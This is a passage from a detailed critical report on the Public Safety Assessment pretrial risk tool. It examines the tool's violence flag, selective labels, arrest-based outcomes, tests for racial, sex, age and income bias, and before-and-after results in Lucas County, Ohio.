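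This leaves the judge to decide what the flag means without guidance from the matrix. Multnomah County avoids the problem by keeping the flag out of its reports to judges, because it did not want to give them what might be misinformation. Staff still score the flag so that researchers can test it. Lovins and Magnuson endorsed the county's choice after seeing the results, and wrote that other places using the PSA had also found that the flag was unreliable and labeled too many people as dangerous.

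Severson and colleagues recommend that New Mexico keep using the PSA but tell judges more about how uncertain its predictions are, especially for violence. A court there could print beside the flag that about 13 in 100 flagged people had a new violent arrest, compared with about 5 in 100 others. The states' different approaches suit their results. In the New Mexico districts, flagged people were 2.7 times as likely as others to have a new violent arrest. In Multnomah County, the ratio was only 1.7, and the flag missed nearly nine in ten of the people who had a violent arrest.

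## What records of released defendants cannot show

The rates of violent arrest in New Mexico and Multnomah County describe people whom judges released. Nobody knows what the people who stayed in jail would have done. Statisticians call this problem *selective labels*, because the judge's decision determines which cases have an outcome, or label, to study. It affects nearly every validation study. It also affected the PSA's development, because the developers dropped half of the cases, including those of many people who were never released.

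### People who stayed in jail

Suppose 1,000 people have the same PSA score. Judges also see information the score leaves out, such as a threat in the police report, and they release the 600 people who look safer. Of these, 180 fail, or 30 percent. If half of the other 400 would also have failed, releasing all 1,000 would have led to 380 failures, or 38 percent. A county that reported a 30 percent failure rate for that score would understate the risk of releasing everyone who has it.

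Records of released defendants can also overstate the failure rate. Some people stay in jail because they cannot pay bail, and being poor does not make someone likely to commit a crime. If only 20 percent of the 400 would have failed, the true rate is 26 percent. Most jails probably hold people of both kinds, so it is hard to tell whether the records overstate or understate the true rate.

The Fulton County study left out 13,695 people for this reason. (APPR's summary swaps two digits and gives 13,965.) About 2,500 of them had left the county's jail, apparently for custody elsewhere. The study's counts show that the missing cases are concentrated at the top of the new-arrest scale.

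| New-arrest score | Share released | Arrested, of those released | Lowest possible rate for everyone | Highest possible rate for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 13% | 10% | 34% |
| 2 | 71% | 20% | 14% | 43% |
| 3 | 56% | 29% | 16% | 61% |
| 4 | 46% | 36% | 17% | 71% |
| 5 | 38% | 45% | 17% | 79% |
| 6 | 35% | 52% | 18% | 83% |

The lowest rate is correct only if police would have arrested none of the people in jail had they been released, and the highest only if police would have arrested all of them. Neither is realistic, but the data cannot rule out either one without some assumption about the people in jail.

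The order of the scores is more reliable than these ranges suggest. Even if police would have arrested 40 percent of the jailed people with a score of 1 and only 5 percent of those with a 6 had they been released, which is hard to believe, the rates for everyone with those scores would be 20 and 21 percent. People with a 6 would still be arrested slightly more often than people with a 1. The likelihood of arrest at each score is less certain. If jailed people with a 6 were a quarter more likely to be arrested than released people with a 6, the rate for everyone with that score would be 60 percent instead of 52.

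One way to narrow the range is to assume a limit on how much jailed defendants can differ from released defendants with similar records, then calculate the best and worst results that limit allows. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) sets out a general method for this. The result is reliable only if the limit is sound, and researchers have to choose and defend that limit themselves.

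Another way to estimate how often detained people would fail if released is to compare strict judges with lenient ones. Suppose cases go to judges more or less at random. Of every 100 people, a strict judge releases 60, of whom 18 fail, and a lenient judge releases 80, of whom 27 fail. The 20 extra people account for 9 extra failures, a failure rate of 45 percent. This method works only if the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, and it can't estimate the failure rate of the 20 people both judges keep in jail.

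A simpler correction gives extra weight to released people who resemble those who were jailed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that this can fail when no similar defendants were released. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so the records may contain no released murder defendants to weight.

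*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that a randomised trial can measure whether judges make fewer mistakes with the PSA than without it, but can only put bounds on how well the PSA would do by itself.

Detention can also make the PSA look less accurate than it is. As Greiner and colleagues point out, judges who use the scores well will jail the riskiest of the high scorers, which leaves the safer ones in the data. In Fulton County, where judges did not have the scores, only 8 percent of released people had a new-arrest score of 5 or 6, compared with 21 percent of jailed people. AUC tends to be lower when few people have extreme scores. But judges may also jail low scorers whose cases contain something alarming, which makes the tool look more accurate than it is because the low scorers who remain are safer.

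Selective labels matter less for the violence flag, because the flag is wrong too often for the absence of jailed defendants from the data to explain it. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calls selective labels the strongest objection to the argument that flags for rare violence are usually wrong. A higher true rate of violence would make the flag right more often, so Pollanen is mistaken in replying that leaving out jailed defendants is conservative. Pollanen's better reply is to double the rate, which in the Harris County example would raise the share of flags that are right from about 10 percent to 19 percent. Jailed defendants would have to be far more violent than this doubling assumes for the flag to be right half the time.

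### An arrest is not a crime

Even if courts released every defendant, researchers could count only arrests, not crimes. Police make an arrest in fewer than half of reported violent crimes and fewer than a quarter of reported property crimes, according to *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (Barabas, Benjamin and colleagues, 2019), a statement by academics who oppose these tools. Police also arrest some people who have done nothing wrong.

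Suppose that 20 of 100 released people commit a crime. Police arrest 8 of them and mistakenly arrest 2 of the other 80. The recorded rate is 10 percent, half the true rate. A validation study would count the 12 people who committed a crime but were not arrested as successes, and the 2 innocent people as failures. Some of the people recorded as false positives for the PSA therefore did commit a crime, and some of those recorded as correctly flagged did not.

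Arrest rates understate how often released defendants commit crimes, but they still put the scores in the right order if police catch the same share of offenders at every score. Police may instead catch a larger share of offenders with long records. Suppose that 20 percent of people with long records commit a crime, as do 20 percent of people without them, but police know the people with long records and catch 60 percent of the offenders among them, compared with 30 percent of the other offenders. The arrest rates would be 12 and 6 percent. A score built on criminal records would appear to identify the more dangerous people, when it had only identified those whom police were more likely to catch. Real differences in behaviour surely explain part of the PSA's accuracy, but arrest data cannot show how large a part. In their Fulton County study, DeMichele and colleagues call arrests "only proxies"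 for behaviour.

The foundation's early wording obscured the difference between crime and arrest. Its 2013 research summary, quoted by Stanford Law School, described the nine factors as the most predictive of "new crime, new violent crime, and failure to appear". The official name for the first outcome was "new criminal activity", although Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) already defined it as an arrest for an offence that can lead to jail. Stanford's fact sheet still used the old name in May 2019. By May 2020, APPR had changed it to "new criminal arrest".

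The new name makes clear that the score forecasts what police will do as well as what the released person will do. It also undercuts the foundation's claim in Harris County that the flag identifies people at elevated risk of "committing a violent crime". But renaming the outcome did not change the data or the points, and APPR still does not consistently distinguish arrests from crimes. Its 2021 research summary treats community safety as a low likelihood of rearrest, and its current description of the PSA uses "arrest-free" and "law-abiding" interchangeably, even though some people who commit crimes are never caught and some who are arrested are innocent.

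The definition has also changed on the timing of the alleged offence. Utah's 2018 version counts an arrest only if the alleged offence took place during release. APPR's 2022 scoring manual keeps that condition for violent arrests but omits it from the broader definition of new arrests. Suppose someone steals a bicycle in January, is released from jail on another charge in February, and is arrested for the theft in March. Read literally, the 2022 definition counts this as a failure on release, even though the theft took place before the release.

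According to Sacramento County Probation (2022), California's validation law requires agencies to measure how well a tool assesses the risk to public safety from "the commission of a new criminal offense". None of these studies can do that, because they count arrests rather than offenses committed.

### Gaps in the outcome records

Researchers do not even see every arrest. The Harvard team had no statewide arrest records for McLean County or Kane County. The gap may matter more in Kane County, which is on the edge of the Chicago area and a short drive from other counties. If the records missed a quarter of arrests at every score, McLean County's true rates would be about 5 percent at a score of 1 and 40 percent at a score of 6, rather than the published 4 and 30 percent. The AUC would probably also be a little too low.

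Missed court dates are easier to count, but their meaning is less clear. One missed hearing counts as a failure to appear, so a person who oversleeps and comes in the next morning can count the same as one who leaves the state. DeMichele and colleagues note that people may miss court because they lack transport or childcare.

The outcome also depends on the judge, because a missed hearing counts as a failure to appear only if the court responds to it. If two people miss hearings because their buses are late, and one judge issues a warrant while the other waits until the afternoon, only the first person is recorded as failing to appear. A county with patient judges will therefore seem to have more reliable defendants. Utah's 2018 definition required a warrant, while the current one also counts summonses. If a court switched to the current definition, its failure rate could rise even if attendance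 stayed the same.

The FTA score doesn't distinguish defendants who forget a court date or have no car from those who are determined to flee. A text message or a bus pass can help someone who forgets or lacks a ride, but it will not stop someone intent on fleeing. A judge who reads a score of 6 as a sign of flight may therefore order conditions that do not address the problem.

Statisticians have begun developing corrections for wrongly recorded outcomes. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025) describes one and applies it to pretrial data from Virginia. The researchers used it to adjust the accuracy of their own model but could not do the same for Virginia's existing risk tool. They also could test their predictions only on released people, so the correction did not solve the selective labels problem.

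### How long people are free, and on what terms

Slow courts leave people on release for longer, which can raise failure rates a great deal. If someone has a 2 percent chance of arrest each month, the chance of at least one arrest is about 6 percent over three months (1 − 0.98³) and about 22 percent over a year (1 − 0.98¹²).

Most PSA studies ignore how long each person was free when they report the failure rate at each score. In McLean County, a case entered the study if the person had at least one day of release, so someone who was free for a day counts as much as someone free for a year. In Fulton County, "released" meant released at any time before the case ended. If high scorers wait longer in jail before they get out, they have less time to fail, and the score looks weaker than it is. If their cases take longer to resolve, the opposite happens. Researchers could deal with both problems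 by reporting arrests per month of freedom.

The terms of release also affect the failure rate. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that a person who has paid bail has a financial incentive to come back to court. Others get reminders or have to report to an officer. An observed failure rate is therefore the rate under whatever conditions judges imposed at the time. Suppose 40 percent of people with a certain score would fail if left alone, but supervision reduces this to 28 percent, which is the rate a researcher will record. If the county then decides that 28 percent is too low to justify supervision and cancels it, the rate will rise to 40 percent.

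### Rates from 2001 to 2011

The newest cases that the developers used are now 15 years old, and the oldest are 25. Age alone does not make them useless. Recent studies have found that the scores still rank people, and a history of missed court dates probably means much the same now as it did then. The likelihoods are more likely to be out of date, for several reasons:

- **Policing:** if a fifth of new arrests in a county are for possessing marijuana, and police stop making them, an arrest rate of 30 percent could fall to 24 percent without any change in how people behave. Old marijuana convictions would still add points.
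- **Court reminders:** if text messages prevent a quarter of failures at every score, the 40 percent rate of missed court in the development data for an FTA score of 6 becomes 30 percent. If the messages work best for people with high scores, the gap between high and low scorers also narrows.
- **Bail law:** in the example of 1,000 people with the same score, suppose that a new law leads judges to release 200 of the 400 they used to jail. If half of those 200 fail, the observed rate rises from 30 to 35 percent, although nobody has become riskier.

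Local studies help, but they also go out of date. RTI's Fulton County study, published in 2023, uses data from before the pandemic. DeMichele and colleagues warn that the county's reforms will change how often released defendants fail, and that the county will need new local data once it adopts the PSA.

### The 2019 statement and its critics

Barabas and colleagues raised several of these problems in the statement they sent to an Illinois Supreme Court commission on pretrial practices in June 2019. That copy has 18 names, and 27 researchers had signed by July, when the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard publicised the statement. They concluded that the flaws in pretrial risk assessment have no technical fix and that courts should turn to other reforms. In a *New York Times* op-ed, *The Problem with Risk Assessment Tools*, some of them called such tools "virtually useless" for identifying who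 will commit violence.

Two days after the op-ed, Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin (2019) replied in *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*. Sarah Desmarais, a psychologist, later worked on the Pennington County study that found that the failure-to-appear score performed poorly, so she does not support the PSA uncritically.

Barabas and colleagues argue that the tools do not measure the legally relevant risks, which are that a person will flee or seriously harm someone. They object especially to tools that combine missed court dates and new arrests in one score. Desmarais and colleagues answer that the PSA scores the two separately. That is correct but answers only half of the objection, because the FTA score still does not distinguish fleeing from forgetting a court date, and the new-arrest score still counts any traffic offence that can lead to jail.

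Barabas and colleagues report that in the PSA's development data, 92 percent of people flagged for violence had no violent arrest, and neither did 98 percent of the others. They write that the most accurate prediction would be that nobody will be violent. This is true if accuracy means the share of correct guesses, but that is a poor test for a rare outcome. In the same data, flagged people were four times as likely as others to have a violent arrest, so the flag has some predictive value. Their argument about how judges read the flag is stronger. They cite an experiment in which people greatly overestimated how often offenders labeled "moderate-high" risk would reoffend. The remedy is to print the rate beside the flag, as Pollanen also recommends.

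Their broadest claim is that no tool can tell one person's risk of violence from another's, because the uncertainty ranges around individual estimates are so wide that nearly all of them overlap. Fulton County's figures contradict this, at least for groups, because the ranges for the lowest level of the violence scale and for level 5 are far apart. Among released people at the lowest level, 4.2 percent had a violent arrest, with a margin of error of less than half a percentage point. At level 5, the rate was 21.4 percent, give or take about 4 points. An individual's risk may still be far from the group's average, and data on other people cannot show how far.

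Desmarais and colleagues respond that the tools estimate *relative* risk, meaning who is riskier than whom, and that researchers should judge them by how well they rank people. That is a good defence of the PSA's AUCs, but it does not justify a county printing a 47 percent likelihood of staying free of arrest beside a score. A judge also cannot tell from a ranking alone whether someone is dangerous enough to detain, since the riskiest person in a safe group may not be very risky.

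The two sides also disagree about arrest data. Desmarais and colleagues write that the PSA does not rely on arrest records, and that the use of arrests to measure new crimes is a problem with the studies, not the tool. The first point is mostly right about the person's past, where the PSA counts convictions and not old arrests. But a pending charge, which may never lead to a conviction, is worth more new-arrest points than any other factor. The second point is wrong about the PSA, because its developers set the points by working out which factors predicted arrests. If arrests are a distorted measure of crime, the distortion is in the points as well as in the studies. (How much it falls on Black defendants in particular is a separate question, which needs data by race.)

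Desmarais and colleagues suggest testing the tools against other measures of crime. Using convictions would exclude many unfounded arrests, but it would miss even more crimes than arrests do. Surveys that ask people what crimes they have committed would catch some of those, if people answered honestly. All of these measures are flawed, but a score that predicted all of them would be more convincing than one that predicts only arrests.

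The PSA's point values are public, so it avoids another of the statement's complaints, that most tools are proprietary and defendants cannot inspect them. Barabas and colleagues are right to worry about using a tool developed in one place somewhere else, though with the PSA this affects the likelihoods attached to the scores more than the ranking of defendants.

Desmarais and colleagues defend the tools largely by arguing that judges without one still look at criminal history, decide in a hurry and set bail that poor people cannot pay. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the PSA with a perfect system. But they also suggest that rejecting the tools means keeping things as they are, which is not what the signatories proposed. A county can end money bail for minor charges or send every defendant a court reminder without scoring anyone. The Pretrial Justice Institute also came out against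 the tools in 2020, objecting that they label people "risky" even when their odds of success are high.

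## Tests for differences by race, sex, age and income

In *More than 20 cities and states adopt risk assessment tool*, the foundation wrote that the PSA had "proven to be both race- and gender-neutral". Its *Risk Factors and Formula* (2016) calls the facts that go into the tool "neutral information". APPR's website now makes the narrower claim that the PSA predicts well across all racial and ethnic groups.

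"Neutral" can mean at least three things:

- **No group labels:** the tool does not use race or sex as a factor.
- **Equal meaning:** people with the same score have the same chance of failing, whatever group they belong to.
- **Equal errors:** among people who stay out of trouble, the same share of each group gets a high score.

The PSA leaves out race and sex, but it can still give groups very different scores. In Pennington County, South Dakota, Zottola and colleagues found that 24 percent of Native American defendants had the highest FTA score, compared with 9 percent of white defendants. According to Sacramento County's 2022 report, California's validation law asks agencies to measure any "disparate effect or bias" in their tools. A tool that gives one group more high scores may have a disparate effect, but it is unbiased in one sense if the same score corresponds to the same risk in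 every group.

### Equal meaning or equal errors

A risk score usually cannot both mean the same thing for two groups and have the same error rates in each. Suppose a court scores and releases 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B. In both groups, police later arrest 40 percent of high scorers and 10 percent of low scorers, so a score means the same thing in either group. But half of group A has a high score, compared with a fifth of group B.

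| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers arrested | 200 | 80 |
| High scorers not arrested | 300 | 120 |
| Low scorers arrested | 50 | 80 |
| Low scorers not arrested | 450 | 720 |
| Base rate of arrest | 25% | 16% |
| High scorers among people not arrested | 40% | 14% |
| Low scorers among people arrested | 20% | 50% |

Among people who are not arrested, those in group A are nearly three times as likely to have a high score as those in group B. The court could even this out by giving high scores to more people in group B, until 40 percent of those not arrested (336 people) and 80 percent of those arrested (128) had them. But then police would arrest only 128 of group B's 464 high scorers, or 28 percent, compared with 40 percent in group A, so a high score would no longer mean the same chance of arrest in both groups.

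A better tool would have the same problem unless it were perfect. Call the base rate p, the share of high scorers whom police arrest v, and the share of arrested people who had high scores t. The false positive rate is then

t × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

For group A this is 0.8 × 1/3 × 1.5, or 40 percent. If two groups have the same v and t but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless v equals 1, meaning that police arrest every high scorer.

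In Pennington County, Zottola and colleagues found no significant racial difference in how new-arrest scores predicted arrest. By their figures, among defendants who scored 5 or 6, police arrested 50 percent of Native Americans and 47 percent of white people. But among defendants with no recorded new arrest, about 34 percent of Native Americans had scored 5 or 6, compared with 19 percent of white people.

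Base rates differ in other places too. In Fulton County, Georgia, police arrested 25.2 percent of released people of colour, compared with 20.4 percent of released white people, and 26.7 percent of released men, compared with 18.4 percent of released women. RTI International concluded that these differences made error rates a poor measure of bias there, and tested only whether scores had the same meaning across groups.

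That choice is reasonable for a judge, who needs to know what a score means for the person in court. Unequal errors are unavoidable when a score has the same meaning for each group and base rates differ, but they can still do harm. If a county orders closer supervision for high scorers, more of group A's harmless members will be closely supervised.

### How the regression test works

Researchers usually test for equal meaning with logistic regression. In Thurston County, Washington, DeMichele and colleagues fitted four models for each outcome:

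1. Race alone, which shows whether the base rates differ.
2. The score alone, which shows whether it predicts the outcome.
3. Race and score together, which shows whether people of different races with the same score have different odds of failing.
4. Race, score and the two multiplied together, which shows whether an extra point raises the odds by the same factor for each race.

The fourth model is

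log(odds of failing) = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × white + b₃ × (white × score)

where "white" is 1 for white people and 0 for everyone else. If a score means the same for both groups, b₂ and b₃ are zero.

In Thurston County, each additional point on the score multiplied the odds of a new arrest by about 1.63 for people of colour and 1.45 for white people. The predicted chance of arrest was about 6 percent for both groups at a score of 1, but at a score of 6 it was about 40 percent for people of colour and 31 percent for white people.

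DeMichele and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the scores have "the same meaning" for both groups, because the difference between the multipliers was not statistically significant. The p-value was 0.128, which means that if there were no real difference, chance would produce one at least this large about one time in eight. The gap may well be due to chance, but the data also fit a real gap of nine percentage points, so the test does not support the conclusion that the scores mean the same thing.

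The researchers also set an unusually strict standard, counting a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.001 instead of the usual 0.05. They justified this by the large sample. A strict cutoff makes sense with hundreds of thousands of cases, where even trivial differences pass the usual one, but Thurston County's sample included only 804 people of colour, and police arrested 146 of them. The multiplier for people of colour was 1.63, so the difference would have met the standard only if the multiplier for white people had been below about 1.28. Such a strict cutoff makes it easier to miss a real difference, which in a test for bias is at least as serious as a false alarm.

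Combining several racial groups into one makes real differences even harder to find. The 804 "people of colour" include 287 Black people, smaller numbers of Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Islander people, and 88 people whose race was not recorded. If the score overstated risk for one of these groups and understated it for another, the errors could cancel out.

### Results by race

Zottola and colleagues compiled the results of regression tests by race from eight places. The table compares their findings with the summaries by APPR.

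| Place | APPR's summary | FTA score differs by race | New-arrest score differs by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | FTA differs, arrests do not | Yes | No |
| Lucas County, Ohio | FTA differs, arrests do not | Yes | No |
| Harris County, Texas | FTA differences small or inconsistent, arrests equal | No | Yes |
| Kane County, Illinois | Measures contradict one another | Yes | Yes |
| McLean County, Illinois | Weak evidence of equal results | Yes | No |
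| Fulton County, Georgia | No evidence that the PSA worsens bias | Yes | Yes |
| Thurston County, Washington | No significant differences | No | No |
| Pierce County, Washington | No significant differences | No | No |

None of the eight studies found a racial difference in the violence scale, though violent arrests are so rare that a difference would be hard to detect. The new-arrest score did fairly well on the tests for racial differences. The failure-to-appear (FTA) score differed by race in five of the eight places, so the foundation's claim that the PSA had "proven" neutral does not hold for that score.

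(For Harris County, Zottola and colleagues may have swapped the two columns, since APPR reports the differences under FTA.)

The assessment can also understate Black defendants' risk. In Kentucky, Black people had lower FTA scores than white people who missed court equally often. DeMichele and colleagues published this result in 2020, using 164,597 Kentucky cases and funding from the foundation. They concluded that the difference did not lead to disparate impact.

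In Lucas County, Black people with low FTA scores missed court more often than white people with the same scores, but Black people with the highest scores missed it less often. The score therefore overstated the risk of Black defendants compared with white defendants at the top of the scale, where a release matrix usually sets the strictest conditions.

The Lucas County researchers also compared error rates and found that false positives were more common among Black people than among others. That is, Black defendants who stayed out of trouble were more likely to have been scored as risky. This difference would be expected if Black defendants had a higher base rate, so it does not prove that the scores had a different meaning for them.

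In Kane County, the Harvard team found modest but statistically significant differences between Black and white people on all three scales. The PSA was more accurate for Black people by some measures and for white people by others. The researchers concluded that they had no evidence that the PSA was "equitably invalid", but could not confirm that it was equitably valid either.

Fulton County's results look contradictory because Zottola and colleagues list racial differences on two scores, while APPR reports no evidence of bias. This may be partly because APPR's summary emphasises one direction of error, stating that the study did not find people of colour scoring higher than their actual outcome rates justified. A score that understated their risk would pass that check, even though the same score would correspond to different outcome rates for different groups.

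Short summaries often omit these details. *Pretrial Assessments*, a research review by the National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies, has a chart with "No" entered for whether the 2020 Kentucky study identified racial bias or disparities. The chart does not show that the FTA score worked differently for Black and white defendants.

Other studies are more favourable. Severson and colleagues report that a 2021 study of Bernalillo County, New Mexico, found no significant difference in accuracy by race. DeMichele, Silver and colleagues (2024), in *Testing predictive biases at the intersection of race-ethnicity and sex*, pooled data from several sites and compared Black, white and Hispanic men and women. They found that the PSA was a valid and consistent predictor of all three outcomes in all six groups. Comparing the six groups separately avoids lumping everyone who is not white into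 one category, but pooling the sites can still hide a county where the scores work badly.

### Native American defendants

Pennington County appears to be such a place. The FTA score had an AUC of 0.64 for white defendants but 0.48 for Native Americans, slightly worse than guessing. Between scores of 1 and 6, the share of defendants who missed court rose from 16 to 47 percent among white defendants but fell from 57 to 40 percent among Native Americans.

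The county's practice of recording only a person's first failure cannot fully explain this. The practice can hide missed court dates among high scorers whom police had already rearrested, but it does not add missed dates to low scorers' records. More than half of the roughly 200 Native Americans with the lowest score missed court, although their records showed no earlier missed date, no conviction and no pending charge.

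One possible reason is that their records were incomplete, since state and national databases may omit cases from tribal courts. Some people may also have had to travel a long way to court. Zottola and colleagues suggest assessing circumstances that can change, as well as criminal history, because research on other tools has found that this works better for Indigenous people.

New Mexico also has many Native American residents, but Severson and colleagues could not test the PSA by race in the state's latest study. Race and ethnicity were missing for 64.6 percent of their 10,872 cases, and only 275 were recorded as American Indian. They recommend that jails and courts record this information in a standard way. Without it, the state cannot tell whether it has the same problem as Pennington County.

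### Men and women

The FTA score also predicts differently for men and women. Zottola and colleagues list four earlier studies that tested for this, in Fulton, Lucas, Thurston and Pierce Counties. All four found a difference, as did their own study. The direction of the difference varies, so no single correction would fix it.

In Thurston County, about 13 percent of women with an FTA score of 1 missed court, compared with about 9 percent of men. The difference between women and men in how much each point raised the odds of missing court had a p-value of 0.021. This is evidence of bias at the usual cutoff of 0.05 but not at the 0.001 cutoff that DeMichele and colleagues used. The choice of cutoff probably explains why APPR reports no significant differences for the county while Zottola and colleagues report one.

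(Zottola and colleagues also have a table of earlier AUC ratings by gender, but it repeats their table by race entry for entry. It rates the violence scale in Thurston County as "good" for women, whose AUC there was only 0.57. Presumably someone pasted in the wrong table.)

In New Mexico, the FTA score was slightly more accurate for women (AUC 0.73) than for men (0.70). The new-arrest score was about equally accurate for both, at 0.66 and 0.67. The violence flag was weak for men (0.59) and weaker for women (0.56). Similar AUCs do not rule out bias. The score could rank women as well as it ranks men even if every woman's chance of arrest were half that of a man with the same score.

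### Older and younger defendants

In *Justice involvement prediction as individuals age*, Silver, DeMichele and colleagues studied 31,527 people aged 18 to 68 in three counties and concluded that evidence that the PSA predicts differently by age was limited. An extra point on the new-arrest scale raised the odds of arrest by about the same factor at every age, and the AUC rose only slightly, from 0.63 for the youngest defendants to 0.68 for the oldest.

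But in the same models, older people were less likely to be arrested than younger people with the same score. Each extra year of age reduced the odds of a new arrest by 1.5 percent. (The paper reports ".15 percent", but its odds ratio is 0.985.) A 30-year age difference therefore reduces the odds by 36 percent. If a 25-year-old has a 30 percent chance of arrest, an otherwise similar 55-year-old with the same score has a chance of about 21 percent, so the older person's score is more than a point too high.

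The new-arrest score is therefore biased against older defendants in this sample by the standard of equal meaning, though the researchers found no effect of age in one of the three counties. When they sorted people into three age bands, as an earlier study of another tool had done, they found that all three scores predicted differently by age.

Average new-arrest scores rose between the ages of 24 and 50, while arrest rates fell. The likely cause is that the PSA counts convictions over a lifetime. The study that tested shorter histories suggests that limiting how far back the PSA counts could help correct this.

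### People who cannot afford a lawyer

Leaving out questions about work and housing removes an obvious source of bias against poor people, but poverty can still affect a person's record, for instance through sentences of time served.

The one study of differences by income is a master's thesis, Duhart Clarke's *Predictive Validity of the Public Safety Assessment for Indigent Defendants* (2020). Duhart Clarke scored 522 people arrested in a large county in the Southeast in May 2018, of whom 280 were indigent, meaning they could not afford a lawyer. Duhart Clarke then matched indigent defendants to non-indigent defendants of similar age, race, sex and charges, which left 376 people.

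The AUC of the FTA score was 0.616 for indigent defendants and 0.612 for the others. For new arrests, the AUCs were 0.717 and 0.748. No difference was statistically significant, but the range of uncertainty around the FTA comparison runs from 0.14 in one group's favour to 0.15 in the other's. A gap of 0.14 would be the difference between a useless score and a good one, so the result is mildly reassuring at best, because the study is too small to rule out a serious problem.

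### Bias that the tests cannot detect

All these tests compare scores with recorded outcomes, so they depend on the records being accurate. Critics object that unequal policing affects both the factors and the recorded outcomes, so a biased tool can pass the tests.

Suppose that 30 percent of released people commit a crime, regardless of race or neighborhood. Police arrest two-thirds of those who do in heavily patrolled neighborhoods and one-third elsewhere, so the arrest rates are 20 and 10 percent. People from heavily patrolled neighborhoods also have longer records, so they all have high scores, and everyone else has a low score. If 80 percent of Black defendants and 40 percent of white defendants live in heavily patrolled neighborhoods, Black defendants are twice as likely as white defendants to have high scores.

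This tool would pass the regression test because police arrest 20 percent of high scorers and 10 percent of low scorers, whether they are Black or white. Yet high scorers are no more likely than low scorers to commit a crime.

The example is extreme, because it assumes that people with long records behave no differently from people without them. RTI acknowledges the problem in its Fulton County report but does not try to measure it. It cites research that police patrol neighbourhoods of colour more heavily, that these neighbourhoods have more violent crime, and that people of colour are more likely to be convicted. RTI could not say how much of the difference in base rates reflected behaviour.

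The objection is probably strongest for minor offences, where police have the most choice about whether to make an arrest. It is weaker for missed court dates, which do not depend on patrols. So although the PSA's new-arrest score does better than its FTA score on the tests for racial bias, those tests are less trustworthy for arrests.

The usual reply is that judges without the PSA read the same criminal records, and they may also add prejudices that nobody can inspect as they can a points table. But a judge can give little weight to an old conviction from a heavily policed neighbourhood, whereas the PSA always gives it the same points. The reply also addresses whether the PSA is less biased than judges, rather than whether it is neutral, and none of these studies compared the PSA's bias with that of judges.

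### The Pretrial Justice Institute's reversal

In July 2018 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, criticised pretrial risk assessment in a statement on bail reform. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018) answered that the tools were valuable for reducing unjust detention, and that it shared the coalition's goal of reducing racial bias.

The Pretrial Justice Institute, a Baltimore nonprofit, had spent years promoting risk tools as a replacement for cash bail. New Jersey adopted algorithmic risk assessment partly at its urging, according to Simonite (2020) in *Algorithms Were Supposed to Fix the Bail System. They Haven't*. In February 2020, the Institute reversed its position. It wrote in its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) that there is "no pretrial justice without racial justice" and that the tools could no longer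 be part of its solution.

The Appeal's *Criminal Justice Group Drops Support for Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* reported that the Institute rejected all such tools, "regardless of their science, brand, or age", because they are derived from data that reflect structural racism. A later report, *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessments*, also argues that tools built from biased data perpetuate the bias.

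*The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* is based on an open letter to the Institute from researchers who support the tools. It reviews the evidence on criticisms that the tools are inaccurate, that they are racially biased, and that they increase detention, and recommends ways to address these criticisms instead of giving up the tools.

In Kentucky the FTA score understated the risk of Black defendants, so the PSA does not always exaggerate it. Evidence on whether a score means the same risk for each group does not address the Institute's objection, which is to the criminal records themselves. A court that took that objection seriously would have to drop the PSA and also rely less on criminal records in deciding whom to release, for example by releasing everyone charged with certain minor offences.

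## Before-and-after studies of places that adopted the PSA

A county can also compare its records from before and after it adopted the PSA. If fewer people miss court after the change, that does not establish that the scores are accurate or that the PSA caused the improvement.

Before-and-after studies don't measure how accurate the PSA's scores are. Suppose 30 percent of released people in a county miss court. The county adopts the PSA and, in the same month, starts sending text reminders that prevent a fifth of these failures. The rate falls to 24 percent, as it would have if staff had assigned the scores at random. In another county the scores may be very accurate, but the rate will stay at 30 percent if judges ignore them and nothing else changes.

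### Lucas County's two sets of results

Lucas County, Ohio, which contains Toledo, began using the PSA in January 2015. The foundation announced the results 19 months later under a headline that credited the tool, *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Works to Reduce Crime, Increase Court Appearances* (Arnold Ventures, 2016). The consultancy Luminosity, which had helped the county introduce the PSA, did the research with funding from the foundation.

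In January 2021 a second team, also with foundation funding, published a study of the county's jail bookings from 2012 to 2018. The team included Christopher Lowenkamp, one of the PSA's designers. According to APPR, the team was "unable to replicate the original results".

| | 2016 release, before PSA | 2016 release, after PSA | 2021 study, before PSA | 2021 study, after PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
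| New arrest | 20% | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| New violent arrest | 5% | 3% | 6% | 4% |
| Missed court | 41% | 29% | 30% | 24% |
| Not released before trial | 17% | 23% | 14% | 20% |

In the second study, the drops in new arrests and missed court dates are half as large as in the first. Part of the difference in new arrests may be due to timing, since people booked in early 2016 had little time to be arrested again by that August. But timing cannot explain why the two studies' figures for missed court dates before 2015 differ. The researchers probably used different samples or counted missed dates differently.

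The result that held up best was that the share of people who were not released rose by six percentage points in both studies. Arnold Ventures played this down, mentioning it only in brackets several paragraphs into its announcement. The announcement began with releases on recognizance, which had risen from 14 to almost 28 percent of defendants, and described this as a near doubling of releases without bail.

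That description leaves out emergency releases. A federal court order capped the jail at 403 inmates, and the county had been releasing people whenever it ran short of space. The share of defendants released this way fell from 39 percent to 5 percent. If they paid no bail, which seems likely, the share of defendants who got out without paying fell from 53 percent to 33 percent.

Holding more people can lower the failure rate by itself. Suppose a county used to release 86 of every 100 people it booked, and police arrested 17 of them again. If the county now holds 6 more, including 3 who would have been arrested again, the new-arrest rate falls from 20 percent to about 18 percent. The scores may have helped judges choose which 6 to hold, but the county would also be jailing 3 people who would not have been arrested again.

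### What else changed in Lucas County

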